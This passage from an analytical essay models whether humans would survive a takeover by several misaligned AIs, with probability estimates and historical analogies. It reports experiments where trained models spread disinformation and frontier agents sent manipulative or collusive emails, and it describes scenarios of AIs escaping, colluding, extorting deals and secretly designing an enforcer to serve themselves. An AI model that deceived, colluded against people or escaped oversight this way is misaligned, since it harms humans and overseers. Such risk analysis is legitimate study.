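| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
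| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The harm increased in five of these six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one post, one of the two models raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But most of the texts remained free of these harms, and harm and success did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often in the sales task but gained almost nothing by it, while Llama became more popular on social media with less disinformation. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 choices, so the gain was not limited to simulated customers. Both models are small and far behind the current frontier.

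Frontier models also behave badly at times without special training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 of them in 20 simulations of a year in business. Typically, four agents ran competing vending machines at the same location, each starting with 500 dollars and aiming for the highest profit. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited dishonesty. The agents exchanged 2,583 emails, and 12.6 per cent of them contained manipulation, threats, attempts at collusion or, most often, false claims. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge 2.50 dollars for standard items and 3 dollars for water.

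An agent's odds of sending such an email were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low, and 1.65 times as high after it had received one. If the chance would otherwise be 10 per cent, either ratio would raise it to about 15 per cent. More capable models were no more likely to send such emails. These associations may not be causal, and a false claim may be a mistake rather than a lie. Still, the results fit the worry that AIs under pressure, or surrounded by AIs that behave badly, will drop standards they would otherwise keep.

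Models that behave safely can still win under competition. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tests whether models act unethically to survive, and the winners of one of its tournaments, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, were two of the models that behaved safely. Mistral Large often behaved unsafely, and it acknowledged this less under competition than on its own.

Results also depend on who made the model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Strategies that scored well then spread through a simulated population. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive populations in up to 77 per cent of runs that started with an uneven mix of strategies. With one way of prompting, GPT-5.4 Mini produced cooperative populations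 in 70 per cent of runs. The model's provider predicted the outcome better than any other factor, so the outcome of selection may depend heavily on which AIs are present at the start.

None of these experiments measured whether a model kept a concern for human lives. They show that competition can make honesty less common within a few rounds of training or selection, which counts against assuming that good behaviour will persist. They also include cases where safe or cooperative models did well. Together, the results justify moderate concern about selection, but they don't support the claim that it removes every value except the desire to grow.

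### How long the concern has to last

An AI that pays to keep people alive must stay concerned about them only until their safety no longer depends on its concern, for example because the AIs have made an agreement that all of them can enforce. If AIs redesign themselves every three months, and we give equal weight to the three chances of loss in the earlier table, concern remains in 72 per cent of cases after five years (20 redesigns) and in 32 per cent after fifty years (200 redesigns).

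The figure may be near the higher end because AIs that can inspect one another may reach binding agreements within years rather than decades, and because each has a reason to keep its own goals stable, whatever they are. The main reason for doubt is that a very slight concern is the part of its goals that an AI is least likely to check for. A reasonable central guess is a 70 per cent chance that an AI's concern for humans lasts long enough, though anything from 40 to 95 per cent is defensible. This estimate covers accidental changes and selection on related traits, but not the chance that a race leaves too few resources to protect people, which the earlier estimate of 60 per cent for slack already includes.

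An AI that wants to keep people alive has some control over how long its concern for them must survive competition. If it expects its successors to care less about people, it has a reason to secure people's protection early, through commitments that its successors and rivals would find hard to undo.

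## How one AI could protect humans from the others

Even if one AI cares about people, has the resources to protect them and passes its concern on to its successors, people may still die because of what the other AIs do. How much the others matter depends on whether that AI can keep people alive by itself.

### One contributor or everyone's restraint

Economists call something a best-shot good if only the largest contribution counts. When several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, for example, one success is enough for everybody. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts. When each farmer on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch.

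A sealed shelter is a best-shot good as long as nobody attacks it, because one AI can build it whatever the others do. A habitable Earth is closer to a weakest-link good, because one AI can ruin it. Suppose five AIs have equal industries and four of them stop growing. The fifth can still overheat the planet alone, after log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more doublings than the five would have needed together. If industry doubles every year, stopping the other four delays the overheating by only a little over two years.

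If people need all n AIs to spare them, and each AI independently has a chance q of doing so, the chance that they all do is q^n. With q at 95 per cent, that is 77 per cent for five AIs and 36 per cent for twenty. Adding AIs makes it more likely that at least one is a payer, but less likely that all of them spare people. The table assumes that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being a payer and a 5 per cent chance of being a holdout, and otherwise goes along with an agreement to spare people. The chance of at least one payer and no holdouts is then 0.95^n − 0.85^n.

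| | 1 AI | 5 AIs | 10 AIs | 20 AIs | 50 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one payer | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| No holdout | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Both | 10% | 33% | 40% | 32% | 8% |

If people survive only when every AI refrains from harming them, adding AIs improves their chances only up to about ten AIs in this example, and reduces them after that. If one AI that is willing to keep people alive can protect them by itself, only the first row matters, and adding AIs keeps improving their chances.

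Correlation between the AIs makes it less likely that at least one will protect humans, but more likely that all of them will hold back. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all the AIs share one outcome, the chance that all of them hold back rises from 77 to 86 per cent for five AIs and from 36 to 65 per cent for twenty.

Best-shot goods have a different problem, which is that each contributor would rather somebody else did the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people leave the work to others most often with best-shot goods and least often with weakest-link goods. Suppose that two AIs each value human survival at twice the resources needed to protect people, and that they can't communicate. In equilibrium each protects people half the time, so a quarter of the time neither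 does. With three AIs, people go unprotected 35 per cent of the time. AIs that can talk to each other could avoid this by drawing lots or sharing the work, so the problem is small unless they are at war.

### Buying the others' restraint

An AI that wants to keep the Earth habitable could compensate the other AIs for holding back. Suppose three AIs have agreed to split the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, so each expects about 6.7 billion. One is willing to give up a millionth of its share, or about 6,700 galaxies, to spare the Earth. The other two are indifferent to people. Sparing the Earth delays all three by a year, and each loses one part in 5.5 billion of its share, or about 1.2 galaxies, as a result.

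Each indifferent AI is better off accepting any offer above 1.2 galaxies. The AI protecting people could therefore keep them alive by giving up as little as 3.6 galaxies, with 2.4 going to the other two AIs and 1.2 lost through its own delay. But it would be willing to give up 6,700, and the others may know this. If the three split the gain from the deal equally, each of the other two receives about 2,200 galaxies. The protecting AI gives up about 4,400, over a thousand times the minimum, and still prefers this to letting people die.

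The deal works only if the AIs can enforce it. If industry doubles every year and shares depend on who grows fastest, an AI that waits a year while the other two break their promises gets a fifth of the galaxies instead of a third, a loss of about 2.7 billion galaxies. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is as bad for the AI as losing 2,700 galaxies for certain, which is more than it receives for holding back.

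Holdouts can also ruin a deal that would benefit everyone. If both of the indifferent AIs insist on 4,000 galaxies, the payer refuses the total of 8,000. The problem is worse with twenty AIs. Each would own a billion galaxies, so the payer would offer at most 1,000, and any one of the other nineteen could block the deal by demanding too much.

An AI that pays others to spare humans also invites extortion. Another AI with no use for the Earth could threaten to ruin it unless it is paid, and could repeat the threat later. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt lists threats as one reason an AI with no interest in people might harm them, perhaps because another AI had hired it to, and expects that the results would probably be worse than death. The paying AI could protect itself by compensating others for real losses and never giving in to threats, if it could prove to them that it would stick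 to this policy. An AI that cares only slightly about human survival is also a poor target, because it would give up less to protect people than an AI that cares a great deal.

Finally, another AI might outbid the one protecting humans. Suppose this rival wants the Earth as a wilderness without people and would give 10,000 galaxies for it. Indifferent AIs would take the better offer. The protecting AI could then let the rival have the planet and move the people elsewhere. This would work unless the rival wanted the people themselves, for example to remake them into something it liked better.

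### A general agreement to leave the Earth alone

An AI willing to give up resources to keep people alive could try to get protection for them written into a treaty that all the AIs need anyway, to avoid war and to divide up space. It would then not have to make a separate deal with each AI to leave people alone. This requires AIs that can make binding agreements, and there are good reasons to think they could.

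In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe several methods that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise is honest, or redesign themselves to make this easier. They might also build a new AI together that represents all their interests, or merge. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that superintelligent AIs would reason in similar ways, so each could predict what the others would do without communicating.

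The same essay argues that even without such methods, AIs that hate each other would still combine against humans, because they could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. In its example, two hostile industrial nations have both discovered a tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. But the nations meet each other far more often than the tribe, so the intended victim finds out about the scheme and makes a better offer, and the two nations reach a deal at the tribe's expense.

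Good cooperation among AIs does not by itself protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and that AIs could respect each other's property but not humans'. An AI that took the Earth from people would keep its reputation with the other AIs unless one of them objected.

Others are more hopeful about alliances. A commenter on the essay expected AIs with some concern for humans to form a coalition around that concern, much as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War, and the remaining AIs to form a rival coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that humans might do the same. But small states can offer soldiers, ports or votes, while humans after a takeover would have almost nothing that AIs needed. Their place in a coalition would therefore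 depend on a member that wanted them there for their own sake.

An AI that wants to keep people alive has a much easier task if the AIs cooperate, because AIs with fixed shares of space lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth. The others could then accept protection for people as a minor clause in their agreement.

#### The bargain in *AI 2027* and a later version

Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrate the difference it makes when one AI is willing to give something up to keep people alive. In *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that cares about what humans want roughly as little as most humans care about what insects want. In the ending where the race continues, Agent-4's successor makes a deal with the leading Chinese AI. The two governments think the deal is an arms-control treaty that a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1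 will enforce, but the AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves. The deal works for both AIs, and neither has any reason to include people in it. Once there are enough robots to replace human workers, a bioweapon kills everyone.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds a third party that does care about humans. Agent-4 escapes and allies itself with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. They gain control over weapons in many countries and prepare to use engineered viruses. They estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its developers. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies get the Earth and the remaining quarter. Consensus-1 again enforces the deal, but this time people survive.

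This is also an example of extortion. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, so their opponent could have expected to gain more than half of everything by fighting. It accepts a quarter because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and the risk of losing everything. It therefore gives up more than a quarter of space, or over 5 billion galaxies, compared with 3.6 in the version of the earlier bargain that gave up the least. A misaligned AI with only a slight concern for people would not have accepted those terms.

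Enforcement is difficult even in the story. The AIs take nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, people shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut cables so that nobody can train a new AI on the rest. One of the forecasters commented that the story felt a bit too fast and too optimistic. The comparison with a takeover is also imperfect, since humans in the newer scenario still control a powerful AI and an army. After a takeover, the AI negotiating for people would itself be misaligned, and it might accept a deal that gives them only a shelter.

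If the AIs built a joint enforcer with a clause about people in its own goals, that clause would also continue to protect people after the successors of the AI that wanted it had stopped caring. The AIs in the scenario are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have given Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on. A mistake is a greater concern for a minor clause that only one AI cares about than for large shares of space, which each AI would check.

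### Guarding and moving people

If the AIs reach no agreement, one that wants to keep people alive may have to defend them against the others. People are harder to defend than computers because they can't make backup copies of themselves, they need air and food, and a single successful attack with a virus could kill most of them. If the defending AI had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attack, its chance of stopping a hundred in a row would be about 37 per cent.

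Whether defence can do better than this depends partly on how much the defender invests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why for cyberattacks. Suppose that a shelter's computers have a hundred flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1 per cent chance that they find the same flaw, so the attack nearly always succeeds. But if the defender finds and repairs all hundred, the attacker has none left to exploit. An AI protecting humans could do that if it had plenty of resources, but one struggling to keep up in a race might not.

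An AI that protects humans could also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. This should work well against indifferent AIs, because they have little to gain from attacking. If shares of space are fixed, an AI that ruins the Earth to save a year gains one part in 5.5 billion. A one in ten million chance of losing 1 per cent of everything it owns would outweigh that gain. If AIs race for their shares, a year's head start could be worth a large part of an AI's future, and only the threat of a ruinous war would deter it. The threat also has to be believable. Once people are dead, the protector gains nothing by starting a war over them, so it would have to show in advance that it would do so anyway. Threats might fail completely against an AI that wants people dead for its own reasons.

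Moving people may be the most reliable option because it requires the least from the other AIs. An indifferent AI has no reason to attack people who are out of its way, and the protecting AI doesn't have to persuade it to slow down. But the protecting AI does need access to people. If three AIs each control the territory where a third of humanity lives, one of them can shelter the roughly 2.7 billion people in its own territory without anyone's permission, but it has to trade or fight for the rest. To prevent human extinction, it needs only a few thousand people and somewhere to put them.

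Sheltered people would be easy to take hostage because everyone would know where they were. Several hidden shelters would be safer than one. If each of five shelters had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving a war, at least one would survive in 97 per cent of cases. The chances would be far from independent if people had caught a virus before they moved in, or if a weapon could find every site.

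### AIs that gain from mass death

None of these options helps if an AI kills most people before an AI that would protect them has enough power to intervene. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent of people on average and cause extinction in 5 per cent of cases, leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds an 8 per cent chance that AIs actively motivated to kill people, or to do something as bad to them, would cause many deaths, and a 4 per cent chance that they would cause extinction.

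A weak AI has more reason to kill than a strong one, because it might still lose to humans. An AI that controls only part of the world may also kill people to keep that control, and a failed attempt to seize power may kill many without putting any AI in charge. But Greenblatt notes that sparing people may help an AI keep human allies for a while.

Having several AIs makes these dangers worse. AIs that share power are usually close in strength, so none of them can be confident of winning. In the early stages, each may still depend on people to run its power stations and factories. The first AI to replace its human workers with robots could cripple its rivals with a pandemic while hardly harming itself.

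Greenblatt's point that more rogue AIs make mass killing more likely follows from the same formula as the hopeful argument that more AIs make it more likely that at least one will keep people alive. If each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of benefiting from mass human death, the chance that at least one would benefit is 14 per cent with three AIs and 64 per cent with twenty. Not all of those AIs would be able to kill on that scale, and the threat of retaliation could stop some that were.

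A protective AI would be less useful against a pandemic than against industrial expansion, because dangerous industrial growth takes years, whereas an AI could release a virus as soon as it had access to a laboratory. If a protective AI and an AI that gains from mass death are equally likely to become powerful first, the protective AI comes too late half the time. Even then, it might prevent extinction. A pandemic that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave 8 million survivors, and an AI that wanted only to weaken its rivals would have little reason to hunt them down.

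Greenblatt's 5 per cent covers takeovers of every kind, so the chance of extinction during a takeover by several AIs should be somewhat higher. If 5 per cent were the risk from a single AI, the risk would be 14 per cent from three independent AIs and 5 per cent from three that always behave alike. About 10 per cent is a reasonable guess for three AIs that are partly alike, though an early agreement between them would probably prevent some of these killings.

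### Rival empires in Africa

People often compare AIs that cooperate at the expense of humans to the European powers that divided Africa. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, these powers agreed on rules for claiming territory there, and no African ruler took part. Over the next three decades, Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Portugal divided most of the continent without going to war with each other. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, France withdrew. The powers were long-standing rivals, but they could negotiate quickly, and each preferred a share of the territory to a war.

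The conference also shows that a clause about protection may have little effect. In its final agreement, the powers promised to watch over the survival of the native tribes and to improve their condition, but nobody enforced this. In the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a private possession, forced labour, hunger and disease killed a great many people, millions by many estimates. It took an international campaign and more than twenty years to end his rule.

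Playing the powers off against each other did sometimes work. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries, defeated an Italian army in 1896 and stayed independent. But Ethiopia had a large army and could pay for weapons, so humans could imitate it much more easily before a takeover than after one.

The comparison is too hopeful in that colonial governments needed African workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they had reasons to keep most people alive that AIs with robots would not have. The comparison is also too gloomy, because the empires had come for land and labour, and respecting African rights would have meant giving up nearly everything they wanted. AIs that had agreed to divide space could spare the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of it. The European powers stopped cooperating in 1914, and their war spread to Africa, where tens of thousands of African porters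 died carrying supplies for their armies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humans could similarly become casualties of a long conflict between AIs.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's effort to end the Atlantic slave trade is the best historical example of one power paying to protect others. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it took an average of 1.8 per cent of Britain's national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 British lives. Britain had a lot to lose, because just before it left the trade, its ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic and its colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar.

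Nearly all of Britain's loss came from falling behind competitors, mostly through trade that it gave up and they took over. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols took only 0.05 per cent of national income, about a thirty-fifth of the total loss. In the first 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. An AI that held back its industry to protect people could lose ground to its rivals in the same way.

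In its campaign against slavery, Britain tried most of the methods open to an AI that would pay to keep humans alive. It paid slaveholders in its empire 20 million pounds, about 5 per cent of a year's output, to accept abolition. It bribed or pressured other governments into signing treaties against the slave trade. But some governments held out, and slave traders could escape British patrols by sailing under the flag of a country that had not agreed to let Britain search its ships. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic each decade. The patrols rescued about 160,000 people in sixty years, according to The Independent.

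Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved much more by changing the behaviour of governments than by intercepting slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that patrols were at best modestly successful, even when they occupied over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet. The decisive change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade under pressure from Britain, which had authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. This suggests that an AI protecting humans may be more effective if it uses force to make a rival restrain itself than if it tries to stop every attack.

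Britain could do this to Brazil because Brazil was much weaker. Britain had less success with its equals. In 1845, a dispute with France over searches at sea forced Britain to suspend their agreement, after which no treaty let Britain act against French or American slave traders. If three AIs were equally strong, one that wanted to protect humans would face rivals more like France than Brazil. It might also have far less time. Britain could keep trying for sixty years and still save the people whom traders had not yet captured, but the AI would have to succeed before humans went extinct.

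On the other hand, Britain was asking its rivals to give up a large and profitable industry, while an AI protecting humans would be asking the other AIs for something they would hardly miss if their shares of space were secure. So they might readily agree to terms that France and Brazil resisted for decades.

The campaign also offers evidence about why a protector might keep paying. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was not enough on its own. Many of the Protestants who led the movement believed slavery was corrupting England and God would punish the country for it, and they had enough votes at important moments to make governments listen. Gwee and Tan also find that moral conviction explains the votes to continue the patrols despite the expense. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of help from other countries may even have strengthened Britain's determination, because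 there was no argument over who was paying too much. An AI might similarly protect people because of a rule about its own conduct, without feeling much concern for them. Such protection could last longer than protection based on kindness, but it could also ignore what people wanted.

Britain gave poor protection to many of the people it rescued from slave ships. Patrols took people off the ships, declared them free and then forced them into bonded labour, according to LSE's summary of research by the historian Jake Subryan Richards. People sheltered by an AI would similarly be alive but have no say in how it treated them.

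### The chance that a payer succeeds

With three AIs, a payer has to deal with two others. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting people dead or remade badly enough to fight for it, so that neither does in about 90 per cent of cases. Suppose also that the payer can shelter some people without the others' agreement half the time, and that when it can't, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting an agreement. Its chance of success is then

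0.90 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 72%

A pessimist might put the chance of hostility at 15 per cent for each AI, the chance of one AI sheltering people by itself at 25 per cent and the chance of an agreement at 30 per cent, for a total of 34 per cent. An optimist might choose 2, 75 and 80 per cent and get 91 per cent. A reasonable central guess is therefore about 70 per cent, though anything from 35 to 90 per cent is defensible. This is the chance that an AI with enough resources and lasting concern for people prevents extinction, provided that some people survive the takeover itself. The chance that it saves most of humanity is lower, because that depends much more on the other AIs' restraint.

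## Combining the steps into an estimate

Greenblatt gives the most detailed published estimate of how many people would die after a takeover, in Redwood Research's notes of September 2025. The estimate covers all kinds of takeover together, so it doesn't directly show whether several AIs would be more or less dangerous than one. But Greenblatt gives a figure for nearly every step, so a reader can change the ones that depend on the number of AIs.

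### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt first estimates the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 15 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. The motive therefore protects people in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent, of takeovers. He lowers the remaining 28 per cent slightly, to 25 per cent, because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

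His figure for extinction from expansion is only 15 per cent. He doesn't explain the gap. But 15 per cent is also the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to keep people alive, and an AI whose motive is too weak to save everyone might still save a few.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
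| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion doesn't cause extinction. The 25 per cent for extinction is roughly the sum of the three figures above it. To get the average share of people who die, Greenblatt estimates that about 35 per cent die in the 75 per cent of takeovers without extinction. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction.

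Greenblatt gives a race between AIs as one reason why a small motive to keep people alive might not be enough. This reason deserves more weight when several AIs hold power. Suppose that 40 per cent of multipolar takeovers lead to a race in which people are protected only if an AI is willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep them alive. Greenblatt gives a motive that large a 30 per cent chance. People are then protected in 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 55 per cent, of cases instead of 72 per cent. If extinction remains the same share of the unprotected cases, the chance that expansion causes it rises from 15 to 24 per cent.

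However, having several AIs also makes it more likely that at least one has a motive to keep people alive. With three AIs and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one has a small motive rises from 85 to 92 per cent, and the chance that at least one has a large motive rises from 30 to 48 per cent. This brings the chance of protection back up to 66 per cent and the chance of extinction from expansion down to 18 per cent. On Greenblatt's figures, the additional AIs make up for most, but not all, of the harm done by the race.

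Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion below the notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25 per cent. It is unclear whether the second figure covers expansion alone. If it does, the chance of extinction from all causes is about a third. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

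Greenblatt also estimated two possible motives separately. He gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spare them, and a 75 per cent chance that trade with outsiders would give AIs enough reason to do so. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But he agreed that they are related, since both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. If AIs cared about people only in worlds where they could also expect a reward, the chance of at least one motive would be 75 per cent. The 75 per cent figure also assumes that the AIs take such trades seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome, so 85 per cent looks too high.

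These numbers are unstable. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then about a third, and later 20 per cent.

### Other published estimates

In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 than to 99 per cent. This is compatible with Greenblatt's 25 per cent for extinction, because billions of people could die while billions survived. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, reported in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano said he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if their environment became uninhabitable. He also described the chance of a takeover within three years as something like a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible. If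 the chance of a takeover is one half and half of takeovers kill billions, the chance of billions of deaths is one in four. The two estimates therefore don't imply the article's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us".

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods. Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo, but he would count most routes to such a future as death.

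Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, gave a 29 per cent chance of either extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity. He gave 8 per cent to outcomes that kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to outcomes that kill fewer than 1 per cent. None of these figures assumes a takeover. Levin then concluded that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. This follows if takeovers are exactly the 37 per cent of cases in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and if the intermediate cases kill half of humanity:

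(29 + 4) / 37 = 89%

A takeover that killed almost nobody would not count. If such takeovers made up a further 20 per cent of all cases, the average would fall to 33/57, or 58 per cent. Much of the difference between Levin's and Greenblatt's estimates may therefore come from which cases they call takeovers.

Levin expects few intermediate outcomes because societies keep deaths low until their defences collapse, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison suits a struggle between humanity and one hostile AI. It is less convincing if several AIs divide the world, because one might shelter the people in its territory while people elsewhere die.

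Some estimates of "doom" cover more than AI takeover. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers the first AIs that humanity would have no plausible chance of stopping, and gives a 20 per cent chance that they will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he gives a 30 per cent chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss, for a total of 44 per cent. These other losses include human dictatorship and nuclear war, so the two figures don't show how likely people are to survive a takeover.

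None of these estimates gives separate figures for one AI and several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest by comparing a single AI with a large population. They prefer the population, but acknowledge that a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer if several AIs would keep fighting. For example, if five independent AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is. If conflict between them then carried a 2 per cent risk of human extinction every year, people's chance of still being alive would fall below 10 per cent after 70 years, and to 0.1 per cent after the 300 years in Greenblatt's definition of extinction.

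Most of the disagreement about extinction comes from whether AIs would have any motive to spare people. If extinction from expansion is as likely as the absence of any motive, Greenblatt's other figures imply that humans survive with a probability of

motive × 0.96 × 0.95

If the chance that at least one AI is motivated to keep people alive is 85 per cent, the chance of extinction is 22 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the chance of extinction rises to 54 per cent. At 12 per cent, roughly the figure one sceptical reader of the notes gave, it rises to 89 per cent. A person can therefore accept the rest of Greenblatt's estimate and still reach a chance of extinction close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

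Estimates of average deaths also depend on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt bases his partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people, and he thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule, or at least need foreign buyers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre, whereas an AI with robots needs neither. This is a good reason to expect more deaths than in a coup, though not necessarily extinction.

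### Joining the two rival arguments

The hopeful argument concerns the chance that at least one AI cares about people, and the opposing argument concerns what the others do. A single formula can include both. Suppose that each of n AIs has a chance p of caring and a separate chance q of holding back from harming people, and that people survive only if at least one cares and all of them hold back:

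P = (1 − (1 − p)^n) × q^n

With p at 10 per cent and q at 95 per cent, the chance rises from about 10 per cent for one AI to 39 per cent for ten, then falls to 8 per cent for fifty. These results are nearly the same as in the earlier calculation with payers and holdouts. The values of p and q are meant only to show the shape of the curve.

The chance of survival rises and then falls because each further AI multiplies the chance that all hold back by 0.95, while the chance that at least one cares grows by a smaller proportion each time. That growth has to exceed 5.3 per cent to make up for the added risk. It is 90 per cent when going from one AI to two, 5.4 per cent from ten to eleven, and 4.6 per cent from eleven to twelve, so survival is most likely with eleven AIs. If q were 99 per cent, the best number would be 23, with a 72 per cent chance of survival. If q were 80 per cent, it would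 be four, with a 14 per cent chance.

The table shows the results under other assumptions. In the rows with correlation, there is a 50 per cent chance that either all the AIs care or none do, and a separate 50 per cent chance that either all of them hold back or none do. In the rows with a race and more than one AI, competition stops any of them from protecting people in 40 per cent of cases.

| Assumption | 1 AI | 3 AIs | 5 AIs | 10 AIs | 20 AIs | 50 AIs |
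|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AIs | 10% | 23% | 32% | 39% | 31% | 8% |
| Correlated AIs | 10% | 17% | 22% | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| One payer can protect people alone | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| A race can stop payers | 10% | 14% | 19% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| Correlated AIs, and a race can stop payers | 10% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 19% | 17% |

Correlation between the AIs makes the chance of survival depend less on how many there are. It lowers the chance when there are few AIs, because the main difficulty is having at least one that cares, and raises it when there are many, because the main difficulty is getting all of them to hold back. If one AI that cares can protect people alone, the chance still rises with the number of AIs.

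A race between AIs lowers the chance that people survive by the same proportion for every number of AIs above one. A takeover by three independent AIs is still safer than a takeover by one unless the chance that the race stops a willing AI from keeping people alive is above 59 per cent. If the AIs are also correlated, a 40 per cent chance of being stopped removes almost all of the advantage of three AIs over one.

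Whether p or q matters more depends on the number of AIs. With five independent AIs, cutting p from 10 to 1 per cent reduces the chance of survival from 32 to 4 per cent, while raising q from 95 to 99 per cent increases it only to 39 per cent. With fifty AIs, the same rise in q increases the chance of survival from 8 to 60 per cent. Only a few AIs are likely to share power, so p probably matters more.

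### Common errors

**Multiplying dependent chances.** To keep people alive, an AI needs slack, its concern for them has to last, and it has to succeed against the other AIs. The central guesses for these steps were 60, 70 and 70 per cent, which multiply to 29 per cent. But secure borders between the AIs would make all three steps more likely. For example, half of multipolar takeovers might have secure borders, with chances of 95, 90 and 90 per cent, while the other half lead to races, with chances of 25, 50 and 50. The averages are still 60, 70 and 70, but the AI now gets through all three steps in 42 per cent of cases. Multiplying the guesses is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, which people who make such guesses easily forget.

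A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that a related mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy", explained why their probabilities differed from Carlsmith's. Splitting an outcome into many steps and giving each a moderate chance can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 80 per cent each come to 26 per cent. One person could split the path to survival this way and another the path to extinction, and both would get 26 per cent, although the two probabilities should add up to 100. It helps to estimate both outcomes and check that they do.

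**Counting copies as separate AIs** is an error that can favor either side. Treating millions of copies as independent leads to the unjustified conclusions that at least one almost certainly cares about humans and that at least one almost certainly refuses to hold back.

A lone AI loses less than a billionth of its resources by sparing people, but an AI racing against rivals can lose several per cent or more. A small motive to spare people is not enough to accept that loss, so the estimate for a race depends on the chance of a large motive rather than the 85 per cent chance of a small one.

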